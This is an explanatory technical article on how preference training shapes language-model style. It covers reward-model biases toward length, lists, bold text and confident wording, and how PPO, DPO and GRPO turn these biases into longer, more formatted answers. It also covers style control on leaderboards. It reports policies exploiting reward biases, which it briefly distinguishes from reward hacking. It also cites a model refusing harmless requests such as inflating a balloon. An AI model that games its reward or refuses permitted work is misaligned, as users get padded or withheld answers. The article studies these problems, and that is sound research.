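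The human judges also had trouble with these pairs. The reported agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the 89 pairs left after excluding ties. Three people tossing coins would agree 25% of the time. The comparison is rough because judges could also vote for a tie, but it suggests that many individual verdicts on length were close to arbitrary. Miscalibration is a poor measure here because even a perfect reward model would often disagree with such verdicts. The difference in skew is more reliable, since the human figure of 33.7% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points with 89 pairs, and 60.1% is far outside it.

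For vagueness, the reward models had a skew of about 61%, while people had a much lower one. Agreement among the judges was also the highest of the five, at 85.7%, but the judges had co-written the paper and knew what it was testing. In the paper's printed example, the vague answer also arranges its claims under short labels, much like a list. Since the reward models strongly favour lists, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for formatting.

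The reward models did not overweight flattery, choosing the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Three chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. A developer who replaces human raters with a chatbot could therefore bias the labels towards flattery.

### Length in newer reward models

Reward models have changed since Singhal and colleagues trained theirs. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for the same kind of correlation, between length and reward among answers to a single prompt. On general instructions it ranged from −0.06 to +0.17. On school mathematics, the four newer models were all within 0.03 of zero, while the oldest was at +0.30. The prompts and the model that wrote the answers differed from those in the earlier work, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with its 0.72,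 but the difference is large. Fein and colleagues note that the newer models' training data had been curated to remove the preference for verbose answers.

A reward model can favour long answers even when the correlation is small. In the test of wordy mathematics answers mentioned at the start, correct and incorrect solutions were normally about 170 to 185 words long, and a language model padded the correct ones to an average of 477 words. The oldest reward model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when both were concise, picking the correct one 49.5% of the time, but it picked the correct one 83.7% of the time when that solution was padded.

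Among the newer models, padding reduced accuracy most in one from the research institute AllenAI. It picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when that solution was concise and only 56.2% when it was padded, although the correlation between its scores and length on ordinary solutions was 0.03. Ordinary solutions to the same problem are probably mostly similar in length, so a correlation among them can miss a bias that appears only when an answer is unusually long.

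## How optimization turns a reward bias into longer answers

A reward model only scores answers, so its bias toward longer ones affects users through a policy trained on those scores. How much longer the policy's answers become depends on the size of the bias, the strength of the KL penalty and the details of the training algorithm, one of which can lengthen answers even when the reward is accurate.

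### From reward to probability

A short derivation shows where the formula for the ideal policy comes from. For one prompt x, training maximizes

Σ_y π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the bracket contains the reward minus the KL penalty. Now consider the policy

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). If this expression replaces the reward in the sum, π_ref cancels and the objective becomes

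β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the best possible policy.

Suppose the reference model gives one of two answers to a question, a long one 30% of the time and a short one 70% of the time. The answers are equally good, but the reward model adds 0.5 to the long one's score for its length, and β is 0.25. The odds of the long answer start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The formula multiplies them by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which raises them to about 3.2. The optimized model therefore gives the long answer about 76% of the time.

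If the short answer is better by 0.2 and the reward model gives it full credit, the long answer still scores 0.3 higher. The long answer's odds grow by a factor of 3.3 and its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.59, so the policy usually writes the worse answer even though the reward model measured the difference in quality correctly. The long answer's probability would stay at 0.3 only if the short one were better by the full 0.5.

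Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.5 means that a rater picks the long answer 62% of the time. A policy that started with both answers equally likely would also write the long answer 62% of the time at a β of 1, but 88% of the time at a β of 0.25. Any β below 1 therefore exaggerates the preference in the labels. The length bonus justified by the WebGPT labels was only 0.23. With the starting odds from the earlier example, even that would raise the long answer's probability to 99% at a β of 0.04 and to 74% at 0.12, the two settings that Singhal and colleagues used. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, but real training stops short of it.

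How well the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward depends on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when large errors are very rare (light-tailed), the best policies become arbitrarily useful as the penalty loosens. When they are more common (heavy-tailed), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base model. The open reward models tested in the paper appeared to be light-tailed. This gives limited reassurance about length bias, because in the two-answer example, loosening the penalty only makes the worse answer more likely. The error always favours that answer, and the policy has no others to choose from.

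### PPO and the length-only reward

Researchers had already noticed that answers grew longer in preference training but had mostly dismissed this as an artefact of PPO. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues studied the problem by running PPO on a seven-billion-parameter model with the three reward models described earlier. On WebGPT, average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

| Dataset | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, PPO | Win rate, length-only PPO | Mean tokens, length-only PPO |
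|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 118 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 252 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 98 |

The increase on Stack is probably an underestimate, because the researchers capped sampled answers at 256 tokens and report that the Stack policy tended to write without limit.

To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after PPO training by length, in 20-token ranges. They calculated the change in average reward within each group, then averaged these changes, giving more weight to groups with more answers. If PPO had only made answers longer, without raising the average reward at any given length, the result would be zero, however much the total reward rose. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 and the gain within groups was 0.02.

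The 2% figure is less precise than it looks because few WebGPT answers from after training were as short as those from before, leaving little to compare. With the stronger KL penalty, which held the lengths closer together, the share of the reward gain not due to length was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still dominated on the first two. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers started near the length cap and had little room to grow. The measure would also count extra reward earned by adding a useful fact as a gain from length.

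Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and trained with the reward

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where len(y) is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target length: 156 on WebGPT, 120 on RLCD and 250 on Stack. The reward is highest at the target and falls on either side of it. It contains no information about what the answer says, or even about the question.

The win rates in the table show how often each policy's answers beat those of its starting model. Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward. With 500 comparisons per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers were half as long as the ordinary PPO policy's, so most of the extra length from PPO barely raised its win rate.

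### Whether the judge was counting words

AlpacaFarm, a set of twelve simulated annotators that run on OpenAI's models, decided these comparisons. If its judgments favor long answers, a policy trained to write them will win whether or not its answers are better, and the near-tie between the two kinds of training would partly reflect a bias that both exploit.

Singhal and colleagues checked this by sampling eight answers from the starting model and submitting the longest. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only policy, but won only 48% of the time. On RLCD they were also longer than the length-only policy's and won 52%. On those datasets, the judge was evidently not choosing by length alone. But on Stack the longest answer won 57% of the time, almost as often as PPO, so length bias could explain most of the result there. The check is imperfect because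 the longest of eight answers may be the one that rambles most, and the judge could penalize rambling but still favor length in well-organized answers.

Other evidence makes a length bias in such judges likely. Park, Ermon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with GPT-4 as the judge, in which models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in their answers. In *BA-DPO* (2026), which compared differently trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter model, versions with longer answers always got higher average scores from the judge, ranging from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for the one with the longest answers.

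The length-only experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much PPO improved the answers. It does show that this judge detected no advantage in using the learned reward models over a length target.

Length-only training may also have brought real improvements. Without the KL penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer (167 and 163 tokens), but win rates were lower (53% and 51%). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which the reference model would rarely write, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

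They also trained a policy on their harmlessness reward model, which scored longer answers slightly lower, and the policy's answers did not get longer. So PPO doesn't lengthen answers under every reward, and the reward models are the most likely source of the length increases in the table.

### The reward hidden inside DPO

DPO needs no separate reward model because it treats the policy as its own. The derivation above expressed the reward in terms of the ideal policy, as β · log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO assumes that the policy in training is already ideal for some reward and works backwards to that reward. The prompt term is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels from their difference, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

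−log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

Here y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. The implicit reward is β · log(π/π_ref), which is positive for an answer that training has made more likely.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) showed with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that this reward can also favour length. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the data on summaries of Reddit posts. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the training data. Lower values of β gave longer answers. In one dialogue run, the length almost doubled within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. The policy's win rate peaked at the same point, and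 after that, only its length and its distance from the reference model kept growing.

Singhal and colleagues saw the same tendency on their own datasets, though the increases were smaller than with PPO. Average length rose to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset, so it isn't obvious how it could push a policy so far beyond them. Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance on answers the trained policies wrote. They conclude that the implicit reward goes wrong on unfamiliar answers, much as a separate reward model can. On this reading, the reward model misgeneralized. But in DPO the reward model and the policy are the same network, so it makes no sense to blame the reward's generalization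 rather than the policy's.

The 30–46% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. An answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens. When the policy writes the answer, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the policy tends to pick tokens that it rates as more likely than the reference model does. Longer answers therefore tend to accumulate more implicit reward, whatever the policy learned from the labels. Answers in the dataset that the policy didn't write don't have this built-in tendency. The doubling in length is a direct measurement, so it still needs an explanation.

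*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is itself sensitive to length. A corrected version of the algorithm performed better and produced answers that were 10–40% shorter. If this argument is right, some of the extra length comes from the algorithm rather than from people's preferences.

### Length without a biased reward

Developers also train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems. A program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the reward doesn't directly depend on length. Answers often get longer during this training anyway. The answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early and much-imitated example, grew steadily longer, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply.

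Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that some of the growth comes from an error in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm used for that model. GRPO has the policy write a group of answers to each question and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Correct answers get a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage. Training then makes the tokens of each answer more or less likely in proportion to

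A_i / |o_i|

where |o_i| is the number of tokens in the answer. This division by length, called per-response length normalization, is the problem. A wrong answer of 400 tokens gets the same total penalty as a wrong answer of 100, so each of its tokens gets only a quarter as much. Among wrong answers the policy learns to prefer long ones. Among correct answers the same division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the credit.

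The two effects need not cancel. Suppose that a group contains a correct answer of 250 tokens and wrong answers of 100 and 400 tokens. The wrong answers also average 250 tokens, so length does not predict correctness. The advantages are in the ratio 2 to −1 to −1. Every answer ends with a stop token, and without dividing by length, the updates to that token are in the same ratio and add up to zero. Dividing by length changes them to 2/250, −1/100 and −1/400, which add up to −0.0045. The policy therefore learns to stop less readily, mainly because the short wrong answer's penalty is divided by only 100.

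To test the argument, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Dr. GRPO removes the division by length, and also the division by the standard deviation, which gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. Answers grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising quickly. As progress slowed, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, but Dr. GRPO's levelled off. On test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. A comparison on a Llama model gave a similar result.

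Length from this source arises because the update rule doesn't match the objective it is supposed to maximize. The reward is correct, so it isn't misspecified. The goal isn't misgeneralized either, since length need not accompany reward in training and the policy therefore has no confounded cue to follow.

The same mistake may have affected earlier preference training. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide by length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They speculate that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text has the same length. One of the five was TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used. If their version contained the fault, it could have contributed to the growth in length they measured, though probably not much, since their harmlessness policy's answers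 didn't get longer.

### How large the GRPO effect is

Researchers disagree about how much the artefact matters in practice. *Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens answers only when correct ones are longer than wrong ones, so it merely amplifies a correlation already present in the policy's answers. This holds when every token has equal weight. The three-answer example shows how it can fail when dividing by length, but also suggests the effect should be small when the answers in a group have similar lengths.

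Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared GRPO's normalization with one that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that all tokens count equally. GRPO was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no prior training in long reasoning, and the model's wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones. Training was stable on a model that had already learned to write long reasoning. The lengths of answers to the same question, relative to their average, varied more than twice as much on Qwen3-1.7B-Base as on the other model, which made GRPO's token weights more uneven.

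Nohara and colleagues also tried a published method that samples sixteen answers and trains only on the eight shortest. On both models, answers unexpectedly became longer than in runs without the filter. They suggest that discarding long answers also discards the penalty on long wrong ones. If so, this penalty does much to limit length, and GRPO weakens it by dividing by length.

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider the bias in GRPO "not very significant", because the effects of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. They see a more serious problem in GSPO, a related algorithm that also divides by length. When they changed only the loss function in their experiments, answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. The training questions also affected length, as GSPO's answers got longer when the researchers added harder mathematics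 problems.

The increase can be small. *R²PO* (2026) found that 100 training steps of GRPO on school mathematics lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. This fits the predicted pattern, but it comes from only 100 test questions early in training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO instead shrank responses almost to nothing. Adding a reward for reasoning quality, without a length penalty, made responses grow without limit. The reward and the task can evidently affect length more than the normalization does.

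### Evidence from recent models

Preference labels are still a source of longer answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, found that the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one in a significant portion of its unfiltered preference data. Controlling for length during DPO made the model's answers substantially shorter but reduced performance somewhat. Not all preference data has this bias. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined artificial preference pairs in which one model writes the chosen answer and another writes the rejected one. Length predicted which answer was chosen in pairs from the Qwen and Gemma model families but not in pairs from Olmo 2, where the larger model wrote the chosen answer but its answer was longer less than half the time.

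*Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes an increase in response length that a biased preference label doesn't easily explain. Responses lengthened rapidly during RLHF, but mostly in the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. The report distinguishes this from reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) because the reward model scored only the final answer. Longer reasoning might have earned higher reward by improving the final answers, but a length penalty later cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy, which means much of the reasoning was unnecessary.

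*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that final answers, as well as hidden reasoning, grew considerably longer as training progressed. The training mixed preference rewards with checkable ones, so the longer answers could have come from the reward model, the checkable tasks or the algorithm. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), by contrast, RLHF made a model's output less wordy. The developers limited responses to 12,000 tokens and did not remove those over the limit from the training data, which discouraged long responses.

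Developers have also started to correct the algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that leave out length normalization. One training run in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) penalized length directly, deducting up to 0.25 of reward from responses that ran past 32,768 tokens and scored no better than their group's average. But the original fault has not disappeared, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, still recommends Dr. GRPO when a model's responses get longer without getting more accurate.

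Some of the growth in reasoning is useful. Nohara and colleagues trained models with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy usually rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On one set of competition problems, a four-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% with responses of more than 12,000. Models that wrote longer responses still tended to do better when the researchers took the most common of many sampled answers, because their answers were more scattered but centred on the right one more often. A user who reads only one response doesn't get this benefit.

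## Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because a list and a paragraph can contain the same words. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used this fact to trace format preferences from the raters to the trained policy. Besides length, they studied bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure".

### Preferences of people, GPT-4 and reward models

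Zhang and colleagues first compared how often each pattern appeared in the chosen and rejected answers of several preference datasets. Some of the labels came from human voters on Chatbot Arena and others from GPT-4. Both tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not.

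As with length, such counts don't show that anyone chose an answer for its formatting. So the researchers took answers that contained a pattern, removed it, and had GPT-4 and six open preference models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each pattern. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the pattern for five of the seven judges, with a tie counted as half a win.

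| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 71.0 or 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |

(The paper's summary and its detailed results disagree on GPT-4's figure for lists.)

All five judges favoured bold text, but they differed sharply on emojis. FsfairX preferred the version without them 85% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that FsfairX's biases match the statistics of its training data, so it seems to have learned specific preferences from that data rather than a general preference for decoration. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, favoured bold text less than the original did but favoured lists more.

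A weak preference can produce a high win rate. GPT-4 called 53% of the list pairs a tie, chose the list in 44.5% and chose the plain version in 2.5%. The list often just decided between responses that GPT-4 otherwise rated equal. A reward model that outputs a score almost never gives two responses the same score, so even a tiny bonus for formatting could push the formatted version's win rate close to 100%.

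### Teaching a reward model to like lists

Zhang and colleagues tested how much data it takes to create such a preference. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4, removed all samples that contained lists or bold text, and trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on the rest. On the test pairs, this model chose the answer with a list 51% of the time and the answer with bold text 57.5% of the time. The researchers then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the label always favoured the formatted one.

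When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time, rising to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. Bold text needed more examples, winning 61% of the time at 0.14% and 88% at 0.7%. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, but the jump from 51% to 71.5% is much too large to be chance.

The result is less alarming than "less than 1% of the data" suggests, because the researchers had removed all other lists. The added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about lists, and the list won in every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the list always wins and nothing else differs, a larger bonus for lists always reduces the training loss. In an ordinary dataset lists sometimes lose, so the same 100 pairs would presumably have a much smaller effect. A few clear examples can have a large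 effect when little else in the data contradicts them. The CoinRun agents, similarly, got much better at pursuing the coin after training with it misplaced in only 2% of levels.

### From the reward model to the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

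Zhang and colleagues tried this with a reward model trained on both kinds of biased pairs. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest. If each answer independently had a 57.1% chance of containing a list, and the reward model always picked an answer with a list when there was one, choosing between just two answers would raise the share to 1 − 0.429², or about 82%. The real increase was probably smaller because content also affects the score, and because a policy tends to format its answers to a given prompt in the same way.

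Training had a larger effect. In ordinary, or offline, DPO, the starting model wrote several answers to each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst answers to each prompt. In iterative DPO, the researchers split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and after each round the newly trained policy wrote the answers for the next. They also ran PPO with the same kind of biased reward. The table gives the share of answers with each format and the scores on two mathematics tests and a coding test, all in per cent.

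| Model | Bold | Lists | School maths | Competition maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

After its first round, the iterative policy was about as biased as the offline policy, which had trained on three times as many prompts. The rest of the increase came from the later rounds, when the policy was writing more formatted answers, so the reward model had more of them to rank first.

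The researchers also replaced the reference model after each round, which weakened the KL penalty. The ideal policy after one round is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the second round gives π_ref · exp(2r/β), and the third gives π_ref · exp(3r/β). Three rounds therefore act like one round with β divided by three. In practice, DPO only approximates this, partly because it used the reward model's rankings here rather than its scores.

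The planted bias may not have been necessary to produce frequent bold text and lists. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a model from an earlier project that involved some of the same researchers. It was also trained with iterative DPO from the same starting model, but with a different reward model and more preference data. It used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%.

### Why formatting is cheap to change

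Formatting changed far more in these runs than ability in mathematics or coding did. The starting model could already write lists, so it only had to write them more often to earn a format bonus, and the same few symbols work on almost any prompt. Solving a mathematics problem takes knowledge and reasoning that may not help with the next one.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about the shadow of a 60-metre building. Both gave the correct length, 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred answer B, which was slightly more rigorous. After the researchers bolded the headings and labels in answer A, without changing its wording, GPT-4 preferred A.

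This makes improvements hard to interpret when the judge is a chatbot. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, iterative DPO raised the policy's win rate from 10.2% to 33.1%. Those win rates are corrected for length but not for lists or bold text, so some of the improvement may come from formatting. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found more generally that such judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of alignment.

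### Style on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to its users' votes, with a strength for each model in place of a score for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, added the style of the answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ · z)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the strengths of the two models, z contains the differences in style between their answers, and γ contains a weight for each difference. The regression estimates the strengths and weights together. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the regression attributes part of those wins to length instead of to the model's strength.

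LMSYS used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Markdown, the notation chatbots use for formatting, makes the last three easy to count. For each feature f, the regression uses

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

and then puts the results on a common scale. Dividing by the sum means that a gap of 20 tokens matters more between short answers. Before rescaling, the length difference is 0.33 in size for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

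The estimated weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while the same advantage in lists raises it to only about 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Much of the voters' apparent preference for lists may therefore be a preference for longer answers, or for what those answers contain.

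Answers on the leaderboard come from different models and differ in many ways besides formatting, which may be why these weights seem very small next to the result from Bharadwaj and colleagues. Their judges chose the structured version about nine times out of ten, but the paired answers had nearly the same content, so formatting could decide the choice.

Even small weights can change the rankings. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tied for sixth place with several other models. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell to eleventh and Claude rose to fourth. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an earlier article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, reported from votes between the two that GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. The style control does not correct for refusals, so these would still count against Claude.

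LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the regression could then attribute the effect of its quality to its length. A style-controlled ranking may therefore undervalue a model whose long answers are worth reading.

The site, now called Arena, still uses the method. Arena's *FAQ* describes style control as an extension of its rating system, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* made the code public. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and emotional tone to the features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard switched to the ordinary formula by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two biases unrelated to formatting, one of them a preference for the answer on the left. The changelog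 gives no current style weights, and the 2024 values may not hold for today's models and voters.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate leaderboard with similar controls, where users also preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers. OpenAI's o3, which did not consistently format its answers in Markdown, rose from ninth place to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone, but returned to ninth when Scale AI also controlled for length and loading time.

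### The case for lists

Formatting can help readers. Numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking or repairing something, and bold labels help people find what they need. Zhang and colleagues assume that an unbiased judge would choose the formatted version about half the time, but this is right only if formatting has no value. In the shadow example, answer B contained raw mathematical typesetting code, which is hard to read if the screen doesn't convert it, so GPT-4's switch to the version of A with bold labels is defensible.

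Raters may knowingly like lists, which would fit the close match between people and reward models on structure. If they do, a reward model that gives lists a bonus accurately reflects their preferences, and a policy that writes more lists does what it was trained to do, so neither has misgeneralized.

Votes alone can't show that the raters' preference is informed, though. Scale AI's users also favoured answers that took longer to load, even though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may have associated the delay with a more thorough answer, but acknowledges that the regression may have missed some other factor. Users could also take headings and bullets as signs of careful work.

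The question raters are asked may also matter. Format biases were weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, than in datasets that asked for an overall preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these specific questions draw attention away from format. This remedy seems to have limits. ArmoRM, which also scores several qualities separately, was neutral on lists but still chose bold text 98% of the time. When GPT-4 labels the data, a reward model can also match its preferences about emojis perfectly without reflecting what people like.

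Raters' well-founded preference for lists in some tasks can lead a reward model to favor lists in tasks that call for prose. Suppose 80% of the training prompts ask for instructions, and raters choose the list 90% of the time. The other 20% ask for personal letters, and raters choose the list only 20% of the time. Lists then win 76% of all comparisons. A reward model that gives every list the same bonus would match this average with a bonus of ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15. It would fit raters' overall preference but predict that they choose a bulleted letter 76% of the time, when they actually do so 20% of the time.

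That error would be reward-model misgeneralization, because the labels contained the right answer. If the training data had included no letters, the fault would be in what the developers asked raters to judge. A developer could test whether the policy is at fault instead by writing the same letter as prose and as a list and comparing the reward model's scores. If the policy still writes bullets when the reward model scores prose higher, it is applying a habit from other tasks to one where that habit lowers its reward.

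## Hedging, vagueness and expressed confidence

Hedging is harder to measure than the number of words or bullet points because people use the term for at least three habits, and preference training affects them differently.

A model that states its uncertainty tells the reader how sure it is. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) give the example "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", in reply to a question about the capital of Mauritania. They call phrases like "I'm not sure" weakeners and phrases like "I'm 100% certain" strengtheners. An answer with neither, such as "It's Nouakchott", is a plain statement.

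Vagueness means making broad or noncommittal claims where a specific one is possible. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early preference-trained model. A pumpkin hit by a cannonball at high speed would probably explode, but when asked what would happen, InstructGPT replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result. It listed some of them, then offered outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it.

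A stock disclaimer or refusal is a phrase that a model attaches to many different answers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, describe a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologized and said it could not give information on anything potentially harmful.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against stated uncertainty in several public preference datasets, including WebGPT. Weakeners, which express uncertainty, appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners, which express certainty, were also slightly rarer in chosen texts, at 2.72% compared with 2.95%. Raters seem to have mildly disliked expressions of doubt without preferring emphatic certainty.

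The researchers then tested a reward model trained on these datasets. It was the oldest of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues later examined. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by an answer that stopped before naming the city, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with strengtheners 0.82 and openings with weakeners −1.86.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model's 5.89-point gap means the plain opening would beat the weakener 99.7% of the time. The labels don't support such a strong preference. If few pairs have weakeners in both answers, the counts imply that an answer with a weakener beats one without about 47% of the time, which corresponds to a penalty of only 0.12 points. Some of the gap may come from the artificial test, since an answer that stops before naming the city is unlike most training data.

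Tests with complete answers also suggest a preference for confidence, though. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions from four benchmarks. All five of their reward models scored wrong answers higher without this prefix than with it. When only the correct answer had the prefix, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The four newer models' training data had been curated against length bias, but this evidently did not remove the preference for confidence.

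In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score to two copies of each answer, from 7 to 10 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other. ArmoRM and the implicit reward of a DPO model consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when raters had originally rejected the answer. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so raters are unlikely to have taught this preference directly. The reward models may have generalized from confident wording, or they may associate high ratings of any kind with good answers. Fein and colleagues used the words "low", "medium" and "high" in a similar test because some models were biased towards particular numbers.

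Different labels can produce a different bias. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), one reward model was trained on pairs in which the chosen answer was politer and contained 37% more hedging words. After this training, the correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging words rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen answers were also longer and had more exclamation marks, so the hedging words may not have been the only cause of this increase.

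### From the reward to what users read

Zhou and colleagues compared models from successive training stages in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. When asked to express their certainty, the models used more weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) than strengtheners (expressions of certainty) before RLHF, and more strengtheners than weakeners after it. When nine chatbots answered multiple-choice questions without being asked to express certainty, only about 5% of their answers contained either kind of marker.

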